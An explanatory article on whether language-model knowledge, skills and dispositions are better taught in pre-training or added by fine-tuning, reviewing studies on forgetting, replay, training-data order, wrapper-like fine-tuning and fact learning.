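# Should Core Capabilities Be Built into Pre-training or Added by Fine-tuning?

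## What do pre-training and fine-tuning each do?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In pre-training, the first stage of development, the model learns to predict the next token across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens from the web, books and computer code. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, narrower dataset so that it answers questions, follows instructions or handles a specialist field.

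Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning can add. Some argue that what a model learns only during fine-tuning is shallower and easier to lose, so developers should teach facts, reasoning and safe behaviour during pre-training. Others point to models that seem to have gained real abilities through fine-tuning.

### The stages and their sizes

Pre-training minimises a single number, the loss. At each position in a text the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss there is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens the average is:

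loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

If a model gives the right token a probability of 50%, its loss at that position is 0.69, and if it gives a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss. Nobody specifies which facts or skills the model should learn. Knowing the capital of Peru helps it finish a sentence about that capital, and something like arithmetic helps it predict the next line of a worked sum.

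Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example of two models that had the same fact but used it differently. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator. Tülu 3 405B, which researchers made by training that model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

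Many developers now end pre-training with mid-training, a final stretch on richer, selected data that often makes up about a tenth of the tokens, though the share varies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-trained on 100 billion, under 2%. The mid-training data included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the models for fine-tuning, so the boundary between pre-training and fine-tuning is already somewhat blurred.

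Post-training is all the training done after the base model, and it has three main methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts paired with the desired answers. Its loss has the same form as the pre-training loss but counts only the answer tokens. Because the objectives are so similar, if SFT teaches less durably, the cause must be the data, the quantity, the timing or the training settings.

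Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better. In the original version, developers use these pairs to train a separate reward model that scores answers. The predicted probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give 50% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

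Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts, making those that score well more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from a program that, for example, checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when developers use a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to protect its existing abilities. Post-training's changes are therefore small partly by design.

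Developers often depart from the conventional order of these methods. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, alternated between SFT and RL to make its R1 reasoning model.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built a research model with 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights) to study whether text about AI systems affects a model's later behaviour. Their record of what went into each stage gives a sense of the proportions.

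| Stage | What the model trained on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | General web text | 500 billion tokens |
| Mid-training | Long documents, higher-quality text, multiple-choice questions | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Two passes over 2.15 million conversations, plus multiple-choice questions | About 4 billion tokens |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | 270,000 pairs |
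| Reinforcement learning | Not used | None |

The model saw 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning, or 0.7% as many.

That ratio is a poor guide to the effort that goes into the largest commercial models. RL needs little prepared text, but the model has to generate attempts, which can be very long, and something has to grade them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more computing power to post-train that model than had been used to pre-train its base model. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. Most controlled experiments on the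 timing of learning use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and fairly light post-training, so they are much closer to the 6.9-billion-parameter model than to the leading commercial ones.

### Knowledge, skills and dispositions

"Core capabilities" covers three things in this debate. Knowledge is what a model can recall, such as a date or a drug's side effects. A skill is a procedure it can carry out on new material, such as solving an equation. A disposition is what the model tends to do, such as refusing a harmful request or telling the truth. Strictly, a capability is something a model can do when it is trying to, which excludes dispositions, since a model that complies with a dangerous request may be able to refuse. People who want safety taught early still call all three capabilities, but an experiment on one may be weak evidence about the others.

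There is direct evidence that how much a model forgets in later training depends both on whether it first learned facts or a skill and on which part of the network is then updated. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) reports experiments on transformers, the network design behind most current language models. The models learned facts and then a procedure for searching a graph, or the procedure and then new facts, and the researchers updated only one part of the network during the second stage. When they updated the attention weights that select which earlier tokens to use, the model learned the procedure to about 91% accuracy and kept about 54% of the old facts. When they updated the feed-forward layers, it learned the procedure almost equally well, at 90.5%, but kept only 28% of the facts. When the models learned the procedure first, updating the feed-forward layers preserved far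 more of it than updating the attention weights did.

### The claim and its main rival

LIMA, a 2023 paper on fine-tuning with very little data, contains a well-known early version of the claim examined here. Lambert quotes it: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, which researchers call the superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training teaches the model a format for dealing with users.

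*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) made the hypothesis testable by measuring how much extra information it takes to get a given score out of a model. Post-training raised the scores of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematical reasoning and from 49.6% to 70.5% on following instructions. It also greatly cut the information needed to reach the best score, which fits the idea that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, known as elicitation. However, the post-training data included the training sets of both benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from practice on similar problems.

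Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, argues more forcefully that the base model should already have basic skills because they are hard to add later. This conclusion is partly based on earlier experiments in which limited fine-tuning failed to teach a skill that was missing from pre-training. Fine-tuning the whole model did work when it lasted about as long as pre-training, but Allen-Zhu counts that as continued pre-training. This makes the claim very hard to refute, since any late training long enough to succeed is reclassified as pre-training. It seems better to separate the timing of training from its length, and to ask whether the same amount of training on a skill is less effective when it comes later.

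*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that the stage at which data is introduced determines how lasting its effect is. It cites two safety studies in which behaviour from pre-training was harder to remove than behaviour from post-training.

The main competing view is that later training can create abilities as well as refine them. The dispute is quite sharp over RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, calls RL "a sculptor, not a source", arguing that it can only reinforce attempts the model already makes. Yet Allen-Zhu grants that prolonged RL can expand what a base model does, and Cursor found that its model's coding scores kept climbing as it scaled RL up twentyfold on an unchanged base model. Rising scores alone don't show that RL created a new ability. A model that goes from solving a problem once in a hundred tries to nine times in ten is far more useful, but it may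 only be doing more reliably what it could already do. Researchers try to distinguish new abilities from better reliability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

### What "shallow" and "brittle" mean

A learned behaviour is shallow if it rests on a small change to the model, with what lay beneath left intact. It is brittle if it disappears after unrelated further training or a small change in the input. Both words are easy to throw around, so it helps to turn them into questions that an experiment can answer:

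1. Does the behaviour carry over to new situations, unlike the ones in the training examples?
2. Does it survive further training on something unrelated?
3. Does it survive small changes to the prompt, such as new wording or some irrelevant text?
4. Does it resist small changes to the weights, such as random noise or a few steps of hostile training?

Whether a behaviour carries over to new cases is the easiest to check, provided the researchers planned for it. Tice and colleagues wrote training documents to match 2,671 of their test questions and none for the other 1,503, so they could compare the two groups. They also put every question in eight formats, varying the wording and the order of the answers, because these details can change which answer a model chooses. Making small changes to the weights is the most direct test of whether training changed a behaviour only shallowly, because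 if the old behaviour comes back, training had not removed it.

A behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another, and failing one does not show that the model learned it late. In one of Allen-Zhu's experiments, each prompt listed three people's birth years, matched three more people to the first three by birth year, and asked when one of the later three was born. Pre-training alone, on a trillion tokens, gave transformers with 8 billion parameters a weak version of this skill. They scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years, and lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text.

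### Forgetting and replay

Most of the argument is about whether a capability survives later training on unrelated tasks, because developers, and then their customers, keep training models. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a model trains only on new data. Researchers described it in neural networks as early as 1989, and it is still a practical problem. *ACLArena* (2026) studies models that go through several post-training tasks in turn. Accuracy on a question-answering benchmark that requires searching dropped from 45.2 to 14.6 after training moved on to e-commerce tasks. Mathematics slipped only from 25.8 to 23.3 after the search training, then fell to 6.0 after the e-commerce training. The e-commerce skill held up best, falling from 34.0 to 29.6. Some abilities are evidently easier to lose than others even when a model learns all of them in post-training, so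 whether an ability lasts cannot depend only on when the model learned it.

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, mixing some earlier data back into the later training. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 Super model by mixing new task data with answers generated by the unmodified model and part of its original post-training data. Replay can work even without the original data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that replaying an approximate substitute reduced forgetting about threefold without impairing the new learning. Adding a mild penalty for moving away from the starting model brought the reduction to more than sevenfold.

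Replay complicates the debate about timing. If a behaviour learned in fine-tuning disappears during later training without replay but persists with replay, the later training is at least partly responsible for the loss.

### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether timing itself matters, an experiment has to give the early and late groups the same number of tokens of the same data, and then the same later training. If the early group sees more of the data, any advantage may come from quantity. If the later training differs, it may erase more of what one group learned.

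In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether including post-training data in pre-training helps a model keep what it learns from that data. They worked mainly with models of 135 million parameters, which they pre-trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained on text about music and then fine-tuned on 200 million tokens about chemistry. In one experiment they also mixed anything from none to all of the music data into pre-training, then post-trained every model on music until it stopped improving. The models ended up about equally good at predicting music text, but those that had seen more of it in pre-training kept more of that ability after the chemistry fine-tuning. A score taken right after post-training can therefore fail to show a difference that appears only after further training.

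That experiment still gave the early group extra music, so in another, every model saw each music token exactly once, and only the split between pre-training and post-training varied. Saving all the music for post-training gave the best result at first, but moving some of it into pre-training gave a better result after the chemistry training. This is good evidence that timing has an effect of its own, though the models were tiny. The measure was also loss on a subject area, because models of this size score near chance on most tasks.

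Few other experiments meet all three conditions, most obviously because of cost. Each change to what goes into pre-training requires a new pre-training run. Tice and colleagues estimate that they used about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and Allen-Zhu estimates that training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000. Researchers therefore tend to run each variant only once, which means they can't measure how much results vary by chance between runs.

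Matching the amount of data across training stages is also difficult. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, but models that received the special documents throughout pre-training saw about ten times as many tokens of them as models that received them only in mid-training. The form of the data also complicates comparison, because pre-training text consists mostly of documents and fine-tuning text mostly of prompts with answers, and converting one into the other changes what the model sees.

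The cheaper alternative is to start from a model that someone else has trained and released. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most developers of such models do not disclose their pre-training data. A researcher who "adds" an ability by fine-tuning therefore often cannot check whether the pre-training data already included examples of it.

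## Why would it matter when a capability is learned?

The music experiment by Feng and colleagues doesn't explain why timing should have an effect of its own. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms with different practical consequences. If fine-tuning is shallow because its steps are small, developers could take larger ones, but if the cause is a small dataset, they need more data, and moving the same few examples into pre-training would achieve little. The strongest case for early teaching depends on a network being able to learn in ways early in training that it can't later. General text surrounding narrow data may also keep a model from overfitting, though that matters mostly for specialist domains.

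### Small steps from a finished model

Fine-tuning usually continues training with a learning rate (which scales each weight update) ten to a thousand times lower than the average in pre-training. Each update moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the new data, and the updates shrink once that loss is low. The procedure doesn't reward removing old abilities that the model no longer uses. So if a model can solve the new task by slightly extending something it already does, fine-tuning will probably change little else.

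Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used artificial tasks because nobody knows exactly which abilities an ordinary language model has picked up from its training text. They counted a model as having a capability if, for every relevant input, a linear calculation on the activity of some layer gives the right answer, regardless of the model's final output.

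In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer on tasks that included counting how often a given letter occurred in a string. In one version, the letter to count was a in 99.9% of the counting examples and b in the other 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the model to count only b, using strings in which b occurred exactly once more than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. After fine-tuning, it did well on strings where this shortcut worked and badly where it didn't.

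The model could no longer report the number of a's, so it seemed to have lost that ability. Jain and colleagues looked for it inside the network by pruning and probing. They first pruned the neurons whose removal most improved counting of a. Removing 5 to 15 of them restored the ability, and performance on b fell accordingly. They also trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, on the output of each block, and in most conditions it could still identify the number of a's. They called the thin layer of new behaviour a wrapper.

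They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task. Models that had seen plenty of examples about b in pre-training relearned to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had seen very few took about 3,000 steps, only a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a model that had never learned to count a, so the speed of recovery is weaker evidence than the pruning.

A more realistic test used models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories. The researchers pre-trained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to leave twists out, and then trained them to put twists back. Some of the six fine-tuned models had never really stopped writing twists, so the fairest comparison is with the two that wrote them in only 12% of stories before this last step, the same rate as a control model whose pre-training contained no twists. After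 30 steps of retraining, those two wrote twists in 56% and 44% of stories, against 31% for the control, but by 3,000 steps all three were between 75% and 81%. Almost all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers scored about 16 stories per model, so the early gaps amount to a few stories. The loss curves are better evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

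Jain and colleagues found that the wrapper result was clearest when they fine-tuned at a hundredth of the pre-training learning rate. At a tenth, fine-tuning changed more of the underlying computation, and in some conditions the old count became harder to read. Their tasks also always gave the model something useful to build on. They defended this by arguing that a model pre-trained on a huge slice of the web is unlikely to lack every ability relevant to a new task. That is plausible for tone, format or refusing harmful requests, but less obviously true of a difficult new skill. For refusals, they warn that unrelated fine-tuning could accidentally remove a safety wrapper.

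Later studies of real language models have mostly supported the wrapper account. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Fine-tuning on this task amplified the mechanism the model already had. Fine-tuning on corrupted examples changed that mechanism only locally, and the model recovered when it was retrained on the original data. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) summarises other work in which fine-tuning mainly changed which ability an input triggers. If so, a model that gets worse at an old task after fine-tuning may still have the ability but fail to use it.

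The picture is less clear when the base model starts out bad at the task. GPT-2 already gets about 98% of the Mary-and-John sentences right, so fine-tuning has little to add. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of mathematics problem on which models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters started with low accuracy. They traced each model's circuit, meaning the components that matter most for a task and the connections between them, before and after fine-tuning. The components stayed much the same, but the connections changed two to three times as much, mostly in the middle layers. Fine-tuning therefore did more than add a thin wrapper, but it did not build the ability from nothing, since it mostly reused parts that pre-training had supplied.

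*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves that fine-tuning can teach a toy network a new feature. In its setting, the correct answer depends on several directions in the input data, called features. Pre-training has found all but one of them and left a spare neuron with weights close to zero. During fine-tuning, the output layer adjusts much faster than the hidden layer. Each hidden neuron's weight vector then keeps its length and can only rotate, at a speed inversely proportional to the square of that length. For the same gradient, a neuron of length 0.01 rotates 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1, so the spare neuron turns towards the missing feature while the trained ones barely move.

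The number of examples needed to learn the new feature grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions and does not depend on how many features pre-training has already found. A network starting from random weights needs more examples than this. So in this setting pre-training makes late learning easier, and the late learning does no damage. The proof needs strong assumptions, including features at right angles to one another and perfect pre-training. Still, it shows that a preference for small changes need not produce wrappers, because when there is nothing to wrap and a spare neuron is available, the smallest change that works is a new feature. Whether large language models have anything equivalent to that spare neuron after trillions of tokens is an open question.

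### A small dataset against a large one

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) attributes the fragility of fine-tuning to dataset size. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because the better a model predicts the next token, the fewer bits it takes to record the actual token. The paper treats training as compressing several datasets at once with a model of limited size. To minimize the total compressed length, the model has to fit the largest dataset best, which leaves only the remaining capacity for the small ones.

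The theorem involves three datasets. D₁ is large and stands for pre-training, D₂ is small and stands for alignment training, and D₃ is a still smaller set of later fine-tuning data. Write k for the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l for the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂, with k very large and l very small. The compression rate γ of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length. Ji and colleagues normalise it by subtracting it from log M, where M is the number of possible texts in their simplified model of the data. The result is:

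dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the normalised rates for D₁ and D₂, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As more fine-tuning data arrives, the model's fit to the small dataset changes about k times as fast as its fit to the large one. For Tice and colleagues' research model, k would be roughly 140, taking supervised fine-tuning as the small dataset. Ji and colleagues call this effect elasticity and compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches a weak spring much further than a stiff one.

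The derivation needs several assumptions:

- Text consists of only two kinds of token, 0 and 1.
- The datasets do not overlap and are statistically independent.
- The probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution (a few texts are very common and most are rare) with the same parameters in every dataset.
- A larger model captures longer stretches of text perfectly, and anything beyond that length gets no credit.

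Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical weakness. For the question of timing, it matters more that the model in the theorem trains on all three datasets together, so the formula doesn't depend on their order. If a small dataset is fragile because it is small, it should be just as fragile when developers scatter it through pre-training, and the theorem cannot explain why Feng and colleagues got different results from the same number of music tokens.

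The signs in the paper are also hard to follow. A lower compression rate means better compression, so subtracting it from log M gives a higher number when compression is better. Yet the paper treats a higher normalised rate as worse, and so interprets its positive derivatives as a loss of fit. The conclusion that the small dataset is the one that deteriorates depends on this interpretation, though the k-fold difference in sensitivity does not.

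The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. In one, the researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters and saved three snapshots along the way. They then trained earlier snapshots on the outputs of later ones, and later snapshots on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier outputs gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The gap may be partly due to the target text, since more predictable text gives a lower loss and the earlier snapshots may have written more predictable text.

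In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In models with more positive training, the positivity of the reviews fell faster at first and then levelled off. It also fell faster in larger models and in versions of one small model that had seen more pre-training text. Swapping the positive and negative reviews gave the same pattern, so the effect isn't specific to positive text. They say that cost kept them from testing elasticity across the whole of pre-training and alignment, and they didn't test whether the same amount of data has a different effect at different points in training.

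### What order does by itself

Two models can see exactly the same data and still end up different because they saw it in a different order. Suppose a model takes one training step on dataset A and one on dataset B. Let g be the gradient of each loss (its slope at the starting weights), H the matrix of second derivatives (how quickly the slope changes) and η the learning rate. As Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, explains, the difference between the two final sets of weights is:

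(weights after A then B) − (weights after B then A) ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The difference arises because the first step changes the point where the second gradient is computed. The approximation's error is of order η³, so the formula is reliable only for small steps.

An example with a single weight x makes this concrete. Let the loss on A be ½(x−1)², which is lowest at x = 1, and the loss on B be 2(x+1)², which is lowest at x = −1. The slopes are x−1 and 4(x+1), and the second derivatives are 1 and 4. Starting from x = 0 with η = 0.1:

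| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.1 × 4.4 = −0.34 |
| B then A | 0 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.4 | −0.4 + 0.1 × 1.4 = −0.26 |

The difference is −0.08, which matches the formula: 0.01 × (4 × (−1) − 1 × 4) = −0.08. In both rows the model ends up closer to the last dataset's target than it would have with the order reversed. This holds for any two bowl-shaped losses of one weight. If their second derivatives are a and b and their lowest points are p and q, the difference is η²ab(q − p), which always points from the first dataset's target towards the second's.

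Further training on B shrinks the effect of the early data. In this example, each step on B closes 40% of the remaining distance to −1. After ten steps on B, a model that began with a step on A is only 0.0006 away from one that never trained on A. Order alone therefore favours late learning, and the claim that early learning goes deeper needs support from something besides order.

Early learning can survive to the extent that later training leaves some of the relevant weights unchanged. Suppose that the loss on A depends on two weights, x and y, and the loss on B depends only on x. Training on B will eventually wipe out whatever A did to x, but it will never change y. A large model has billions of weights, so there is plenty of room for this, but the protection comes from the lack of overlap and would work just as well for something the model learned late.

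Sweeney confirmed that the order of training data leaves a trace in real language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After one training step on each of two datasets, comparing the formula's prediction with the actual weights identified which dataset a model had seen first in 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The trace faded with further training. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers typically train language models with optimisers such as AdamW, which keep running averages of past gradients. Sweeney reports that under AdamW the effect of reordering grows with η instead of η², which makes it larger when η is small. These experiments are much smaller than a comparison of trillions of tokens of pre-training with a short fine-tune, but they show that training on the same data doesn't guarantee the same result.

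### Early data and spare capacity

Timing could matter because of a critical period, a window early in training when a network is unusually easy to shape. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers that Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained in the late 2010s, first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, later training on sharp pictures did not fully repair the damage. The researchers compared this to animals whose sight never develops normally after early deprivation.

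It is not clear that language models have such a window, or that it would come at the start. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far each training example moved a model towards its final weights, in 18 runs with models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000. Towards the end, 8–10% of examples were pushing the weights away from their final values. Literature contributed more early in training, and science and technology more later. Distance to the final weights is only a rough measure of learning, since a small change to the right weights could matter a great deal. But these results fit poorly with the idea that the earliest data matters most, and they give some support to the common practice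 of saving technical material for later.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested whether early data interferes with later learning. They trained language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, splitting the training into two equal halves. In the first half, each model saw either English or one other corpus (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, every model saw three parts English to one part of the other corpus. The models that started on the other corpus finished with higher English loss than those that started on English, at all three sizes and for all four corpora.

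Harwani and Zheng explain this by arguing that training on the early data uses up part of the network, which is then hard to repurpose if the model is short of capacity. Their evidence comes from small image classifiers that they trained first on pictures with random labels, then on the real task. The smaller classifiers never fully recovered, while the largest did almost as well as if they had started on the real task. The larger networks also had less overlap between the neurons most active on the random labels and those most active on the real task, which matches the two-weight example above.

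The language-model result has a serious confound, however. English-first models spent 87.5% of their training on English and the others 37.5%, so the English-first models saw more than twice as much of the language they were tested on. Harwani and Zheng respond that each half of training was long enough for the models to largely converge. That is doubtful, because the billion-parameter model saw only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, or 1.4 bytes per parameter. A model trained on so little text would be expected to do better with more English, regardless of when that English came in training.

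Their proposed remedy was to replace 30% of the updates throughout training with batches from a small sample of the English that the model would meet later. This reduced both the English loss and the combined loss on both corpora, so the gain in English was not offset by worse results elsewhere. It also helped when English came first and the other corpora second, which is closer to how developers train models. But when the 100-million-parameter models saw no English in the second half, the remedy made almost no difference to their loss on code and mathematics, though it still helped with German and Finnish. Code and mathematics may share enough with English text for a late start to do little harm, whereas a new language shares less.

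*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on order within pre-training because it kept the data fixed and changed only its sequence. Elgaar and Amiri trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, in random order or sorted by one of three measures: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. At 1 billion parameters, they had the resources to train only the random and verb-variety versions.

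They describe the effects as sparse and sometimes negative. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, but made no difference at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on superlatives such as "at most" by about 14 points, and sorting by age of learning had no consistent effect. In a small model, reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage. Random order also made models of up to 160 million parameters less stable late in training, but the differences narrowed as the models grew.

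This is some reason to doubt that order matters much in large models, as long as each kind of text keeps appearing. But the sorted sequences only changed the mixture, putting more code early or more web pages late. None excluded a whole skill until general training was over, as happens when developers leave a capability to fine-tuning.

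## Can new facts be taught after pre-training?

Knowledge of facts is the easiest capability to test, because an answer is either right or wrong and researchers can invent facts that no model has seen. The best-known experiments on teaching facts date from 2023, when Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on biographies of invented people. They found that fine-tuning often failed to repair facts that pre-training had stored badly, but this doesn't mean that fine-tuning can't teach new facts.

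### Stored but not extractable

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each person got a biography with one sentence per detail, worded using about 50 templates. They pre-trained a model with 124 million parameters on these biographies alone, going through them 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half. The model had been trained on the second half's biographies but not on any questions about them.

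The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Yet it had memorised the biographies. Given the preceding text, it predicted the first token of each detail correctly over 99% of the time. A model with 682 million parameters that read each biography 1,350 times also failed. A fact is "stored but not extractable" when a model can recite the text that contains it but can't produce it in answer to a question.

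Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to find out why. When a probe read the model's internal activity partway through a biography, it could identify the employer only about 2% of the time. At the token just before the employer's name, accuracy jumped to 100%. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birth date, this birth city and this degree works at Meta, without linking the employer to the person's name. A question supplies only the name, so it lacks the other details the model needs to recall the employer.

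Varying the biographies changed this:

| What the model saw in pre-training | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
| Five biographies per person, reworded, details in the same order | 41% |
| One biography per person, sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five biographies per person, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, plus questions about half the people | 86.6% |

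When each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies, probes could recover all six details from the name alone. Varying the biographies of only some people also raised accuracy for the others.

The first four rows don't compare early with late teaching of facts, because every model learned the facts in pre-training and the questions in fine-tuning. Only the variety of the text differed. In the last row's run, the questions came earlier, but they made up 80% of the entries, so the model saw a great many of them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare its behaviour to studying to pass a test, because it first learned the facts about half the people from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

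### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

The biography models never had to learn new facts during fine-tuning about the people they were tested on. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied fine-tuning on new facts, using real facts and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting its top answer and 16 random samples each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was the case for 36% of their questions.

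They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm.

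By 50 passes the model had learned everything in the set, and it had become worse at recalling facts it knew before. Gekhman and colleagues treat this as a measure of hallucination, the production of false statements as if they were facts. A simple formula explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

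If half of the examples are unknown, the formula gives about 41% when the model has learned only the known half and about 36% when it has learned both halves. When every example was unknown, accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) suggests that training on facts that pre-training stored poorly can lead a model to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. This fits the biography results, since a model can't use a name to find an answer if it has linked no facts to it.

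Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their factual knowledge from pre-training and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it. But they presented each new fact as a single question and answer, repeated up to 50 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models did badly on facts presented in one fixed wording even during pre-training, so Gekhman and colleagues' poor results could come from repeating the same wording as much as from teaching the facts after pre-training.

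*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) has a similar problem. It taught a model the identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions. After fine-tuning, the model gave the right identifier for only 5.8% of the terms left out of training, and almost all of those were ones it could occasionally produce beforehand. But the identifiers are arbitrary, so a model has little basis for working out one from another.

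### What a new fact can connect to

A model that has really learned a fact should be able to draw consequences from it. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can often answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) traces how this works in the open model OLMo-7B. Fine-tuning stores the link from John Doe to Tokyo as a change in some of the weights. Other parts of the network, which fine-tuning hardly needs to alter, look up that link and convert Tokyo into Japanese.

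How well a model can reason from a new fact depends on which layers store it. With the first 24 of its 32 layers frozen, the model still learned the facts perfectly, but the right consequence fell from first among the possible answers to an average of 6.5 places lower. Freezing only the last eight layers barely harmed this kind of inference, but it did impair the reverse kind, in which the model has to recall an old fact before it can use the new one.

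Feng, Russell and Steinhardt propose that a model acquires this machinery when it meets the consequences of facts it already knows, because it can then lower its loss by learning to derive them. If a consequence comes first, the model can only memorise it. To test this, they invented a rule that paired each city with an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They taught the pre-trained model facts and consequences about 80 people, then fine-tuned it on "dax" facts about new people and asked for the matching animals. Models that had seen the facts first, or facts and consequences mixed together, did much better than models that had seen the consequences first. They found the same effect of order in other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

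The paper's title attributes the machinery to pre-training, but in this experiment the researchers created it by briefly training a finished base model. The important factor was that the model saw the facts before their consequences. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for early teaching, though it suggests that a model will get little use from a new fact if it hasn't learned how to use facts of that kind.

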